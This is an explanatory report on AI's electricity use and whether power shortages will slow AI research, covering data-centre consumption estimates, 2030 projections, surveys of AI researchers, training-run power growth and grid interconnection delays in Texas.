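# Will energy limits slow AI research, and how can AI use less energy?

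## How AI uses electricity and where it can be saved

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips, most of them in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. They also run email, banking, video streaming and most other online services, but forecasters expect AI to account for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use. A single large new data centre can draw as much power as a city.

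Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether a shortage of electricity will slow the development of AI. Some expect it to, while others think developers will find and pay for the supply they need. They also disagree about whether to prioritise models that need less computation, chips that do more with each unit of electricity, or more generation and grid capacity for data centres. Both disagreements depend on a few definitions and on figures with wide margins of error.

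### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the worldwide consumption of data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 55 GW.

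Grid operators have to provide for peak demand, which is higher than the average. Developers also request larger grid connections than they expect to fill, because they want spare capacity for faults and maintenance. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that American data centres use only around half of their connection capacity, though they warn that good records are lacking. Multiplying a connection request in gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours per year may therefore give twice the energy that the site will use.

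The same gap appears in the global figures. *AI energy use*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA data to put the consumption of AI-focused sites at 155 TWh for all of 2025, an average of under 18 GW. Capacity grew during the year, and the two counts may not cover the same buildings, but some of the difference comes from installed equipment that was not running at full load.

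### What the electricity does

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that recent training runs for frontier models, the most capable of their time, took around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies split this work across up to hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Epoch AI, cited by Our World in Data, estimates that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 0.31 TWh of electricity. The power needed for a frontier training run has roughly doubled each year.

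Before that final run, researchers test designs and abandon many of them, and companies train models that they never release. In Ostrovsky's comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute (the arithmetic operations a model takes, or the capacity to perform them). These experiments are the use of electricity closest to research itself, so an account of how a power shortage would slow research has to include them.

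Inference means running a trained model to answer a question, write a program or make an image. One chatbot reply takes on the order of 100 trillion operations, about a trillionth of the number in a frontier training run. Inference uses a lot of electricity in total because there are so many requests. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025.

GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. The rest runs the other processors, memory, network equipment and cooling, or is lost when transformers and power supplies convert grid electricity into a form that chips can use. In modern sites, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates, picks up heat from the servers and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

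Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. Smith and colleagues estimate that American sites with AI equipment averaged 1.145 in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all American data centres.

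At a power usage effectiveness of 1.145, cooling and power conversion outside the servers take about 13% of a data center's electricity. Ostrovsky writes that cooling consumes a significant share of the electricity the chips don't use. But if the chips use 40% of the electricity in the same building, other computing equipment uses nearly half, much more than cooling does. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate studies.

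### How much goes to training, and how much to inference

Smith and colleagues, drawing on the market research firm Omdia, provide the best recent estimate. Training accounted for about 35% of the power draw of American AI servers in 2024, and they expect this to fall to roughly 20% by 2030, with inference taking the rest. The IEA also describes the shift towards inference as decisive but gives no percentage. Our World in Data reaches a similar view by noting that Grok 4's final training run used about 0.2% as much electricity as AI-focused data centres did in 2025. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out the experiments behind that run and every other model in training that year.

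None of these estimates includes a separate figure for research. Smith and colleagues divide all AI work into training and inference, with no category for experiments. They estimate that about a third of AI servers' electricity in 2024 went to training models and two-thirds to using them, though training's true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

Companies publish little about how AI's electricity use is divided among different kinds of work. Google and OpenAI have each published a figure for the energy an ordinary text prompt uses. The IEA deliberately assumed a higher figure than is likely, 1 watt-hour per prompt, and calculated that ten billion prompts a day would use about 3.6 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Most of the capacity that companies plan must therefore be for other work, such as training, video generation or agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks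 on their own). No company that has published a per-prompt figure has explained how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

Even more basic data are missing. The IEA had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from the company's water figures. Firms that design their own AI chips rarely reveal how many they install, as Smith and colleagues found when they tried to count them. The United States has no complete inventory of its data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

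### The four terms that set energy use

For any kind of AI work, total energy is the product of four terms:

energy = number of tasks × operations per task × energy per operation × PUE

A task can be a reply to a prompt, a video or an entire training run. Suppose a service answers a billion prompts a day, each reply takes 100 trillion operations, and the hardware in practice performs 100 billion operations per joule, a round number chosen for illustration. Each reply then uses 1,000 joules, or 0.28 watt-hours (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Data-center overhead, at a PUE of 1.145, raises that to 0.32 watt-hours. Over a year the service uses about 0.12 TWh, an average draw of 13 megawatts.

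Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, and doubling another cancels the gain. Each of the usual proposals acts mainly on one term:

| Measure | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Usage limits, higher prices, or ordinary software in place of AI | Number of tasks |
| Smaller or more specialised models, shorter answers, reuse of stored results | Operations per task |
| More efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic, fuller use of servers | Energy per operation |
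| Better cooling and power distribution | PUE |
| New power plants, grid connections, on-site generation | None |

New supply changes none of the four terms. It lets data centres obtain more electricity and therefore run more tasks. A company short of power can get the same extra output from more supply or from lower energy per task, but the two affect total consumption differently. The terms also influence one another, since people may run a task more often if it becomes cheaper.

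PUE cannot go below 1.0, which limits how much electricity better cooling can save. An old facility that lowers its PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but a new AI site already at 1.145 could save at most 13%.

There is more room to reduce energy per operation, partly because servers draw power while they wait. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. They put average utilisation, the share of its computing capacity that a server uses over a year, at 80% for training and only 20% for inference by 2030. Inference is lower because companies must keep enough servers ready for the busiest hours. A server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, and is busy a fifth of the time, averages 3.6 kilowatts, of which 1.6 are used while idle. On these assumptions, about 44% of an inference server's electricity is used while it is idle,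 compared with about 5% for a training server. The utilisation figure for inference is based on conversations with industry experts and very little measurement.

### Current totals and projections for 2030

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, or 3% of world electricity demand, close to the 945 TWh in its April 2025 *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*. It projects that use at AI-focused sites will grow from 155 TWh in 2025 to about 465 TWh in 2030, accounting for two-thirds of the total increase.

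Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for the United States in 2030, more than three times the 2024 level. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, offers three scenarios instead of a central figure. In its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the top of the range is about double the bottom.

| Source | Scope | Recent use | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
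| IEA, 2026 | World, without cryptocurrency mining | 415 TWh (2024), 485 TWh (2025) | About 950 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States, without cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| EPRI, February 2026 | United States; capacity data include cryptocurrency mining | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh |

Comparing these forecasts by percentage can be misleading because they assume different totals for national demand. EPRI's highest case is 17% of American electricity in 2030 and the laboratory's is 15.3%, but the laboratory's is the larger amount of energy. Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast national demand of roughly 5,500 TWh, while EPRI's numbers imply about 4,600 TWh.

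Some of the other disagreements arise because the estimates count different things. S&P Global estimates worldwide use in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh, which is between half and two-thirds of the gap. The rest is probably due to method, because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

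Estimates for 2030 depend even more on the method. Smith and colleagues take forecasts of server and chip shipments, multiply the number of machines in service by the average power of each, and then multiply by PUE. Any error in those forecasts carries into their result, and recent editions have cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half, while raising expected revenue because each chip is larger and more expensive. The result also depends on how the servers run once installed. With the same hardware, raising both idle power and inference utilisation from 20% to 30% increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh.

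EPRI bases its projections on how many construction projects developers will finish by 2030. Its low scenario includes most of the sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario includes all of both, plus 30% of early-stage projects. A wave of announcements pushed the range about 60% above EPRI's 2024 projections. However, announcements are a poor guide to what will be built, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project and withdraw the applications they no longer need. When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Thomas Wilson of EPRI said it was very uncertain how many projects companies would complete (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

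The difference between the IEA's and the Berkeley laboratory's estimates is the hardest to dismiss, because both are built from server shipments. In its 2025 report the IEA expected American data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, which is about 220 TWh less than the laboratory's new figure. This gap is larger than the total used by American data centres in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute it to different assumptions about shipments. Their assumptions are more recent, which is a reason to prefer their number for the United States. If they are right and the rest of the IEA's projection holds, the world total in 2030 would be about 1,170 TWh rather than 950 TWh.

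However, their projection leaves out changes in the availability of grid power, so 649 TWh is what data centres would use if the electricity arrived on time. The IEA allows for delays in grid connections and equipment in its central case, which may be another reason its figure is lower.

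## What surveys of AI researchers say about energy

The projections for 2030 come from people who study servers and power grids. AI researchers, by contrast, know how much computing their experiments take and what they would give up if they had less. Most surveys cover energy indirectly, through questions about computing resources, research priorities or AI's future share of national electricity use.

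### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. For its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, AAAI (2025) had 24 experienced researchers write on 17 topics. It also surveyed the wider AAAI community on the same topics and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half lived in North America.

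Two of the 17 chapters bear directly on electricity. "AI & Sustainability" covers AI's own energy use and its environmental applications, and "Hardware & AI" covers the machines that models run on. Each chapter summarises the responses on its topic, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body). In the chapter on ethics and safety, most of the percentages match whole numbers of people out of 160 (58.75% is 94 out of 160), which suggests that about a third of respondents answered those questions.

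A percentage from the sustainability chapter therefore describes only the respondents who picked that topic, not all 475. Having fewer respondents also widens the margin of error. For a share p of n respondents, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap between two answers to the same question needs a different formula, because a respondent who picks one remedy cannot also pick the other. If the answers have shares p and q, the margin on the gap is 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²)/n).

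| People answering | Where AAAI had about this many | Margin on a result of 50% | Margin on a gap between 40% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | Whole survey | ±4.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| 261 | Reasoning | ±6.1 points | ±10.1 points |
| 147 | Embodied AI | ±8.1 points | ±13.4 points |

Suppose 147 people chose the most promising remedy for AI's energy use, with 40% choosing efficient models and 30% choosing new power supply. That lead could easily be due to chance, but it probably would not be if all 475 had answered in the same proportions.

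These margins assume a random sample, but AAAI's respondents chose whether to take the survey and then which topics to answer questions on. They tended to pick topics they worked on. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% called it relevant to their own research, and the figure for embodied AI was 74%. AAAI warns about this bias in its embodied AI chapter. People who study the environmental impact of computing are presumably more likely to answer the sustainability questions, so those answers may overstate how much the field as a whole worries about energy.

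The survey is least reliable for researchers at companies that train very large models, whom a power shortage would affect first. About 90 of the 475 respondents worked at companies of any kind. If they answered questions on a given topic at the same rate as all respondents did on embodied AI, about 28 of them answered, and a result of 50% from 28 people has a margin of error of more than 18 percentage points.

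The form of a question also limits what its answers can show. On AI safety, 74% of respondents backed education as a key strategy, 72% technical research and 61% regulation. These figures total more than 200%, so respondents could evidently choose several options. A question about energy remedies in the same form would show which ones researchers support but not how they would rank them, and the disagreement is about the ranking.

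AAAI's panel also includes people from companies that supply AI infrastructure. Bill Dally of Nvidia and Norm Jouppi of Google contributed to the hardware chapter, and Amy Luers of Microsoft to the one on sustainability. Lucy Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) introduces a later video discussion on sustainability between Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, whose subjects included AI's effect on infrastructure and how to invest in grid capacity. Nvidia sells AI chips, and Google and Microsoft build data centres, so their staff know the constraints at first hand, but the companies also have a financial interest in which remedy governments favour. AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, told Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the society planned to add chapters in the coming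 months.

### Whether researchers run short of computing

Most researchers would notice a power shortage only indirectly, through a longer wait for GPUs, a higher rental price or a smaller allocation from their employer. In many surveys, questions about compute are therefore the closest thing to a question about electricity.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers in the United States about what held their projects back. The authors, who work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, collected contact details for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in industry AI jobs. In spring and summer 2022 they received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together from about 1.7% of the people on those lists.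 Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, the same proportion as in the AAAI survey, and 29% in industry.

Respondents to a survey by Gelles and colleagues rated talent well above compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their project's budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while a fifth would first buy more or better compute. Respondents said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one because of compute.

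Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they did not have enough compute. A team that runs a smaller experiment, or tests three designs instead of ten, may learn less even though the project survives. If a power shortage raised the price of compute, much of the effect on research might be revisions like these, which would not appear in counts of cancelled projects.

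The result also depends on who answered. Researchers who already used more compute were more concerned about future access to it. Most respondents did not train frontier models, so the finding that talent is the main constraint describes the field's ordinary projects better than its largest ones. An academic who needs little compute may still build on a model that a company trained with an enormous amount. If a power shortage delays that model, her work slows too, even though she would truthfully have told CSET that her main problem was hiring.

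Another difficulty is that the survey measured which input was scarcest at the existing supply. A group with plenty of GPUs and two unfilled positions will name talent, but it may name compute if it loses half its GPUs. The input that limits the pace of research can therefore change when supply does, and the argument over electricity is about a future change in supply.

Gelles and colleagues listed five possible drivers of AI progress and asked whether each had driven progress in the past decade and would drive it in the next.

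| Driver of AI progress | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Compute fell from first place to fourth, and better algorithms rose from last to first. If respondents were right, a power shortage would slow the field less than its past growth suggests, because more of the progress would come from better algorithms. But they answered months before ChatGPT was released. Since then, the largest training runs have kept growing, so the leading companies have not acted as though compute matters less. The two inputs are also hard to separate, because researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute.

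Other surveys have asked what would happen if the supply of an input changed. Gelles and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which most experts expected progress to rise by at least 50% if compute were unlimited. That survey did not ask the same about talent or data, so we can't use it to compare the importance of the three. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked how AI's present capabilities would differ if the past supply of researchers, data, compute, funding or algorithms had been different.

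This is a better model for a question about power than asking people to name their main obstacle, because respondents estimate the effect of a change. But its five inputs do not include electricity, and the effect of having less compute would not exactly match the effect of a power shortage. Chips have become cheaper and more efficient, and a researcher imagining a past with less compute may be thinking of slower chips or smaller budgets. In a power shortage, a company could have enough chips and money but not enough electricity to run the chips.

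### Forecasts of AI's share of electricity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts about AI's electricity use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected training and running AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, compared with a baseline of 1.0%.

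The panel is much broader than the AAAI or CSET samples. It has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Staff at leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, were over-represented, making up 14% of the people invited but 28% of those who responded. The institute weighted the responses to correct for both imbalances, which changed the results little.

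These forecasts demand more of experts than an opinion question does. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave low, central and high estimates. The institute ties rewards to accuracy, and the median forecast of 7% can be checked against the outcome in 2030. Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

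Under this forecast, AI's share of US electricity would grow sevenfold, but its energy use would grow about ninefold because the national total is growing too. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that all US data centres use roughly 4.5% of national electricity today. They used 192 TWh in 2024, which implies a national total of nearly 4,300 TWh, 1% of which is 43 TWh. For 2030, the Berkeley laboratory assumes a total of roughly 5,500 TWh, 7% of which is 385 TWh, or an average draw of 44 GW.

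The baseline looks about right for 2024 but already low for 2025. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused sites worldwide used about 103 TWh in 2024. If the United States accounted for 46% of this, the same as its share of all data-centre electricity, its AI sites used about 48 TWh, or 1.1% of the national total. The same calculation gives around 1.7% for 2025. An out-of-date baseline can pull forecasts down, since people tend to adjust from the number they are shown. Another of the panel's baselines also turned out to be low. The institute gave respondents a baseline of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, but the study behind that number later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

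A forecast of power consumption cannot by itself show how much of a power limit the experts expected, because it combines the power AI companies will want with what they will be able to get. A forecast of 7% could mean that companies will want only 7%, in which case power is no obstacle, or that they would use 10% but can connect only enough for 7%, in which case it is a serious one.

In the Berkeley laboratory's projection, which ignores grid limits, Smith and colleagues put all US data centres at 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030. If data centres' other work stayed at roughly its 2024 level of 144 TWh, AI would use about 505 TWh, or 9% of the national total. The experts' forecast of 7% is about a quarter lower. The gap could be due to expected delays in getting power, or to growth in ordinary online services, which would leave less of the total for AI. The panel's forecasts also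 came out earlier, in November 2025, while the laboratory's came out in June 2026, after a further wave of construction plans.

Even with these doubts, the median expert does not seem to expect electricity to stop AI's growth before 2030, since a ninefold rise would require many new power connections. The forecast could still be right if a shortage delayed particular projects or moved some of them to other countries, where they would not count towards the US share.

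The path after 2030 is harder to interpret. The forecast implies that AI's share of electricity will grow by about 38% a year from 2024 to 2030, but by only 5.5% a year over the following decade. Forecasters could have given those numbers because they expect the grid to run out of capacity, demand for AI to level off, or chips and models to become efficient enough to hold consumption down.

### Which remedy researchers prefer

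There is less evidence on remedies, and much of it concerns environmental harm rather than power shortages. These problems can require different measures. Replacing a gas plant with a solar farm of equal output cuts emissions but doesn't give data centres more electricity. Building an additional gas plant eases a shortage, but it also increases emissions.

King's College London's *AI engineers don't feel empowered to tackle sustainability crisis, new research suggests* (2025) describes a survey of 23 machine-learning practitioners in Britain and elsewhere. They tended not to count a model's environmental impact as part of its performance, and felt detached from the issue. "As an individual, I suppose you can't really do much," one respondent said. The sample is far too small to estimate percentages for the profession, but it suggests that surveys of preferences need careful interpretation.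 Engineers may consider efficient models the best remedy and still not work on them if employers and journals reward accuracy instead.

*From Perception to Action* (2026) comes closer to a ranking, although it is a study of chatbot design and not a survey of AI researchers. It asked 77 participants, in an open question, how to make conversational AI more sustainable. Infrastructure and green energy came up in 46% of the responses, and the efficiency of models and algorithms in 25%. People answering an open question write down what occurs to them first, so leaving out efficiency does not mean they rejected it. Green energy is also a familiar answer to almost any question about sustainability, which may partly explain its higher share.

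Researchers' specialities could skew the result the other way. Someone who writes training software knows where it wastes computation but may know nothing about how long an electrical transformer takes to arrive. If AI researchers ranked efficient models first in a poll, the result would partly reflect what they know. Electrical engineers might rank the grid first for the same reason.

### What opinion can show about a physical limit

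The populations and wordings differ so much that an average of these surveys would mean nothing.

| Survey | Who answered | Question closest to a power limit |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | 533 US researchers, most of them academics | Whether compute, data or talent holds projects back |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers | How capabilities would differ if past inputs had differed |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 people, most of them academics; fewer on each topic | Sets of questions on sustainability and on hardware |
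| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | 339 experts, about half from policy and economics | AI's share of US electricity in 2030 and 2040 |

How much power data centres can draw in 2030 depends on how quickly utilities build substations and lines, how many turbines manufacturers can deliver and how soon regulators approve new sites. Publishing at AI conferences doesn't give researchers special knowledge of these things. If 80% of AI researchers expected a shortage, that would show how common the expectation was, and perhaps how they would plan around it. Utilities' connection queues and manufacturers' order books would be better evidence of whether a shortage is likely.

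Researchers know much more about how a cut in compute would affect their work. They can judge which experiments they would drop first, whether a smaller run would answer the same question, and how much computation their code wastes. These judgements help predict how much a given cut would slow research, which grid operators cannot estimate.

A question about whether energy limits will slow AI research mixes the two kinds of knowledge. Respondents may agree because they expect blackouts, higher prices, or government restrictions on data centres on environmental grounds. Someone who expects a month's delay gives the same answer as someone who expects progress to halve. A more useful question would be how much later a researcher's group would produce its main results if it had 20% less compute next year than planned. Nobody could fully check the answer, because the year with the planned compute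 would never happen. Careful wording can also fail. The Forecasting Research Institute had to drop a question about AI in schools because so many respondents had misread it.

The people best placed to answer such a question are those who decide how the largest AI companies divide their computing between experiments, training and customers. There are few of them, and surveys don't reach them well. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of those 20 may have had no say over how their company used its chips.

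## The case that electricity will slow AI

People who expect electricity to slow AI argue that demand for power can grow faster than the supply. The power needed by the largest AI data centres more than doubles each year, and a company can build one in two years or less. The power lines, substations and generating plants that supply it often take longer. If this continues, developers will have the money, chips and buildings for new data centres before they have the electricity to run them. Power would then be the binding constraint on AI, meaning that more of any other input would not speed it up.

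### The "Watt's Law" argument

In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, Maryam Cope argues in general terms that electricity could slow AI. Cope starts with the history of chips. For decades, engineers shrank transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, which let them fit more on each chip, a trend known as Moore's Law. The smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, so a chip with more of them did not get much hotter. This second trend, called Dennard scaling, let computing improve for years without a matching rise in power.

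Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current and become unreliable when the voltage is too low. Chipmakers turned to adding more processor cores, and later to specialised chips such as GPUs. Cope concludes that AI capability depends on the available power multiplied by how efficiently the whole system uses it, which she calls "Watt's Law". She measures efficiency in tokens per joule, where a token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes.

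Cope's main claim is that "power is now the significant binding constraint on AI progress", but her rule does not establish this. Tokens per second always equal joules per second multiplied by tokens per joule, even if developers have plenty of electricity and too few chips. Showing that power is the scarce input requires evidence that demand for it is growing faster than supply.

Cope's main industry source is ASML, which makes the machines chipmakers use to print the smallest transistors. At its 2024 investor day, ASML warned that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry did not deal with cost and power. ASML knows the limits of chipmaking as well as anyone, but its warning was conditional, and it benefits when customers worry about energy because it sells the equipment for making more efficient chips.

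Cope accepts that markets can relieve power shortages over time, but she worries that the United States may not have that time, because rival countries are investing heavily and could build computing capacity faster. Even this broad version of the argument is about a delay of unspecified length.

### How fast power per training run is growing

The most detailed evidence on demand is in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared. It forecasts the peak power needed for the largest training runs by separating the growth in power into three parts. Since a run's power is its energy divided by its length, the growth rates combine as follows:

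growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in duration)

A longer training run needs less power because it spreads the same work over more days, using fewer chips at once. Recently, compute has grown by a factor of 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.26. These rates imply that power grew by a factor of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27, a year, close to the 2.2 that EPRI found for the largest runs from 2018 to 2025.

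| | Recent growth per year | EPRI's assumption to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of training run | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Resulting power per run | 2.2 times | 2.6 times (2.2 to 2.9) |

The lower efficiency figure, 33% a year, is the average of two historical estimates, 26% from 47 chips sold since 2010 and 40% from nine widely used AI chips. The higher figure also includes the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter, less precise numbers. On paper, the switch doubles the operations per joule, which adds about 15% a year when spread over five years.

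EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly because many already last about 100 days. If they grew 26% a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. A run longer than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Competition pushes companies to finish much sooner than that.

At the middle of each range, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.42 a year and duration by a factor of 1.15. Dividing 4.2 by their product gives 2.57. EPRI reached its central estimate of 2.6 by repeatedly drawing random values from the three ranges, and 80% of the results lay between 2.2 and 2.9.

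Small differences in these rates make a large difference over five years. EPRI's trend line starts at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Growth of 2.2 times a year brings that to 4 GW by 2030, and growth of 2.9 times brings it to 16 GW, which gives EPRI's range for a single training run that year. For 2028, EPRI expects 1–2 GW. By comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing about 22 MW, and xAI trained Grok 3 in a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

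Much of the expected acceleration comes from the assumption about how long training runs last. If runs kept lengthening by 26% a year and the other middle values held, a 2030 run would need about 5.7 GW instead of 9 GW. EPRI also warns that the three inputs affect one another. A company that cannot lengthen its runs might build a bigger cluster or settle for less compute. More efficient chips could lead companies to train larger models and use as much power as before.

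Another EPRI estimate is lower, at about 2.3 GW in 2030, a little over half the low end of the main range. It starts from the same 80 MW but assumes that power grows 1.95-fold a year, the rate measured directly from the hardware of leading AI supercomputers. Some of those machines were for ordinary scientific computing, so they may not follow the trend in frontier training.

AI companies have sometimes expected faster growth than any of these estimates. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over connected sites, though it published no concrete plan to build such a cluster.

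EPRI's forecast describes how much power developers would want if they kept scaling. EPRI did not model how much suppliers could deliver, and it says it is unclear whether that demand can be met. If power per run stayed fixed and the other inputs to EPRI's formula took their middle values, training compute could grow only 1.6-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold now. Even if power kept growing, but more slowly than developers want, the largest runs would fall behind the present trend unless chips improved faster than EPRI assumes.

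### The largest sites

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has also grown, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range for training runs. Epoch tracks the sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, so its figure has a different basis from EPRI's.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has risen faster than power, doubling every seven months (about 3.3 times a year). Dividing this rate by the growth in power suggests that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has improved by roughly 40% a year, in line with the better recent chips. Even with these gains, the power of the largest sites has more than doubled every year.

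*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranks the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. The data center figures exclude cooling. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order could be different.

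If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest site Epoch expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 GW. Supporters of the argument could read this gap as the first sign of a slowdown, but Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has begun, and a company could still start a larger one and finish part of it by 2028.

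A single training run may also use less power than its site's capacity. Companies often divide a data centre among several jobs, and EPRI notes that they may build a larger one than they need so that they can keep their options open. The record shows how much power developers want at one place, which matters most to the local utility.

### Why a grid connection takes longer than a data centre

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Quartz (2026), a business news site, reported that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months. Developers can build quickly because they control the site, can pay for extra crews and can open one building while still working on the next.

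They have much less control over interconnection, the study, approval and building work needed before a large site can draw power from the grid. The new process at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, shows why this takes time. In 2026 ERCOT combined applications from sites of 75 MW or more into one study, called Batch Zero. It has to study them together because each site changes the flow of power on lines that the others will use. If one developer withdraws, neighbouring sites may need different equipment.

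Applicants had to submit their documents in July 2026, including a computer model of how the site's equipment would behave on the grid, because a large data centre that suddenly stops drawing power can disturb the voltage for everyone nearby. ERCOT (2026) told its regulator in August that only about 18% of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable at first. Developers get 24 days to correct a faulty model.

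The study results were due on 9 April 2027. ERCOT expected to publish a final plan for the necessary transmission lines in autumn 2027, more than a year after the applications. By then, a fast developer could have finished its first buildings, but utilities would still have to find routes for the lines, get permission to use the land, and build the lines and substations.

Even a site that needs no new lines has to wait. ERCOT checks four times a year whether the grid would stay stable with the next group of power plants and large users connected. Sites that met the 1 August 2026 deadline could expect to start drawing power in the first quarter of 2027, five to eight months later.

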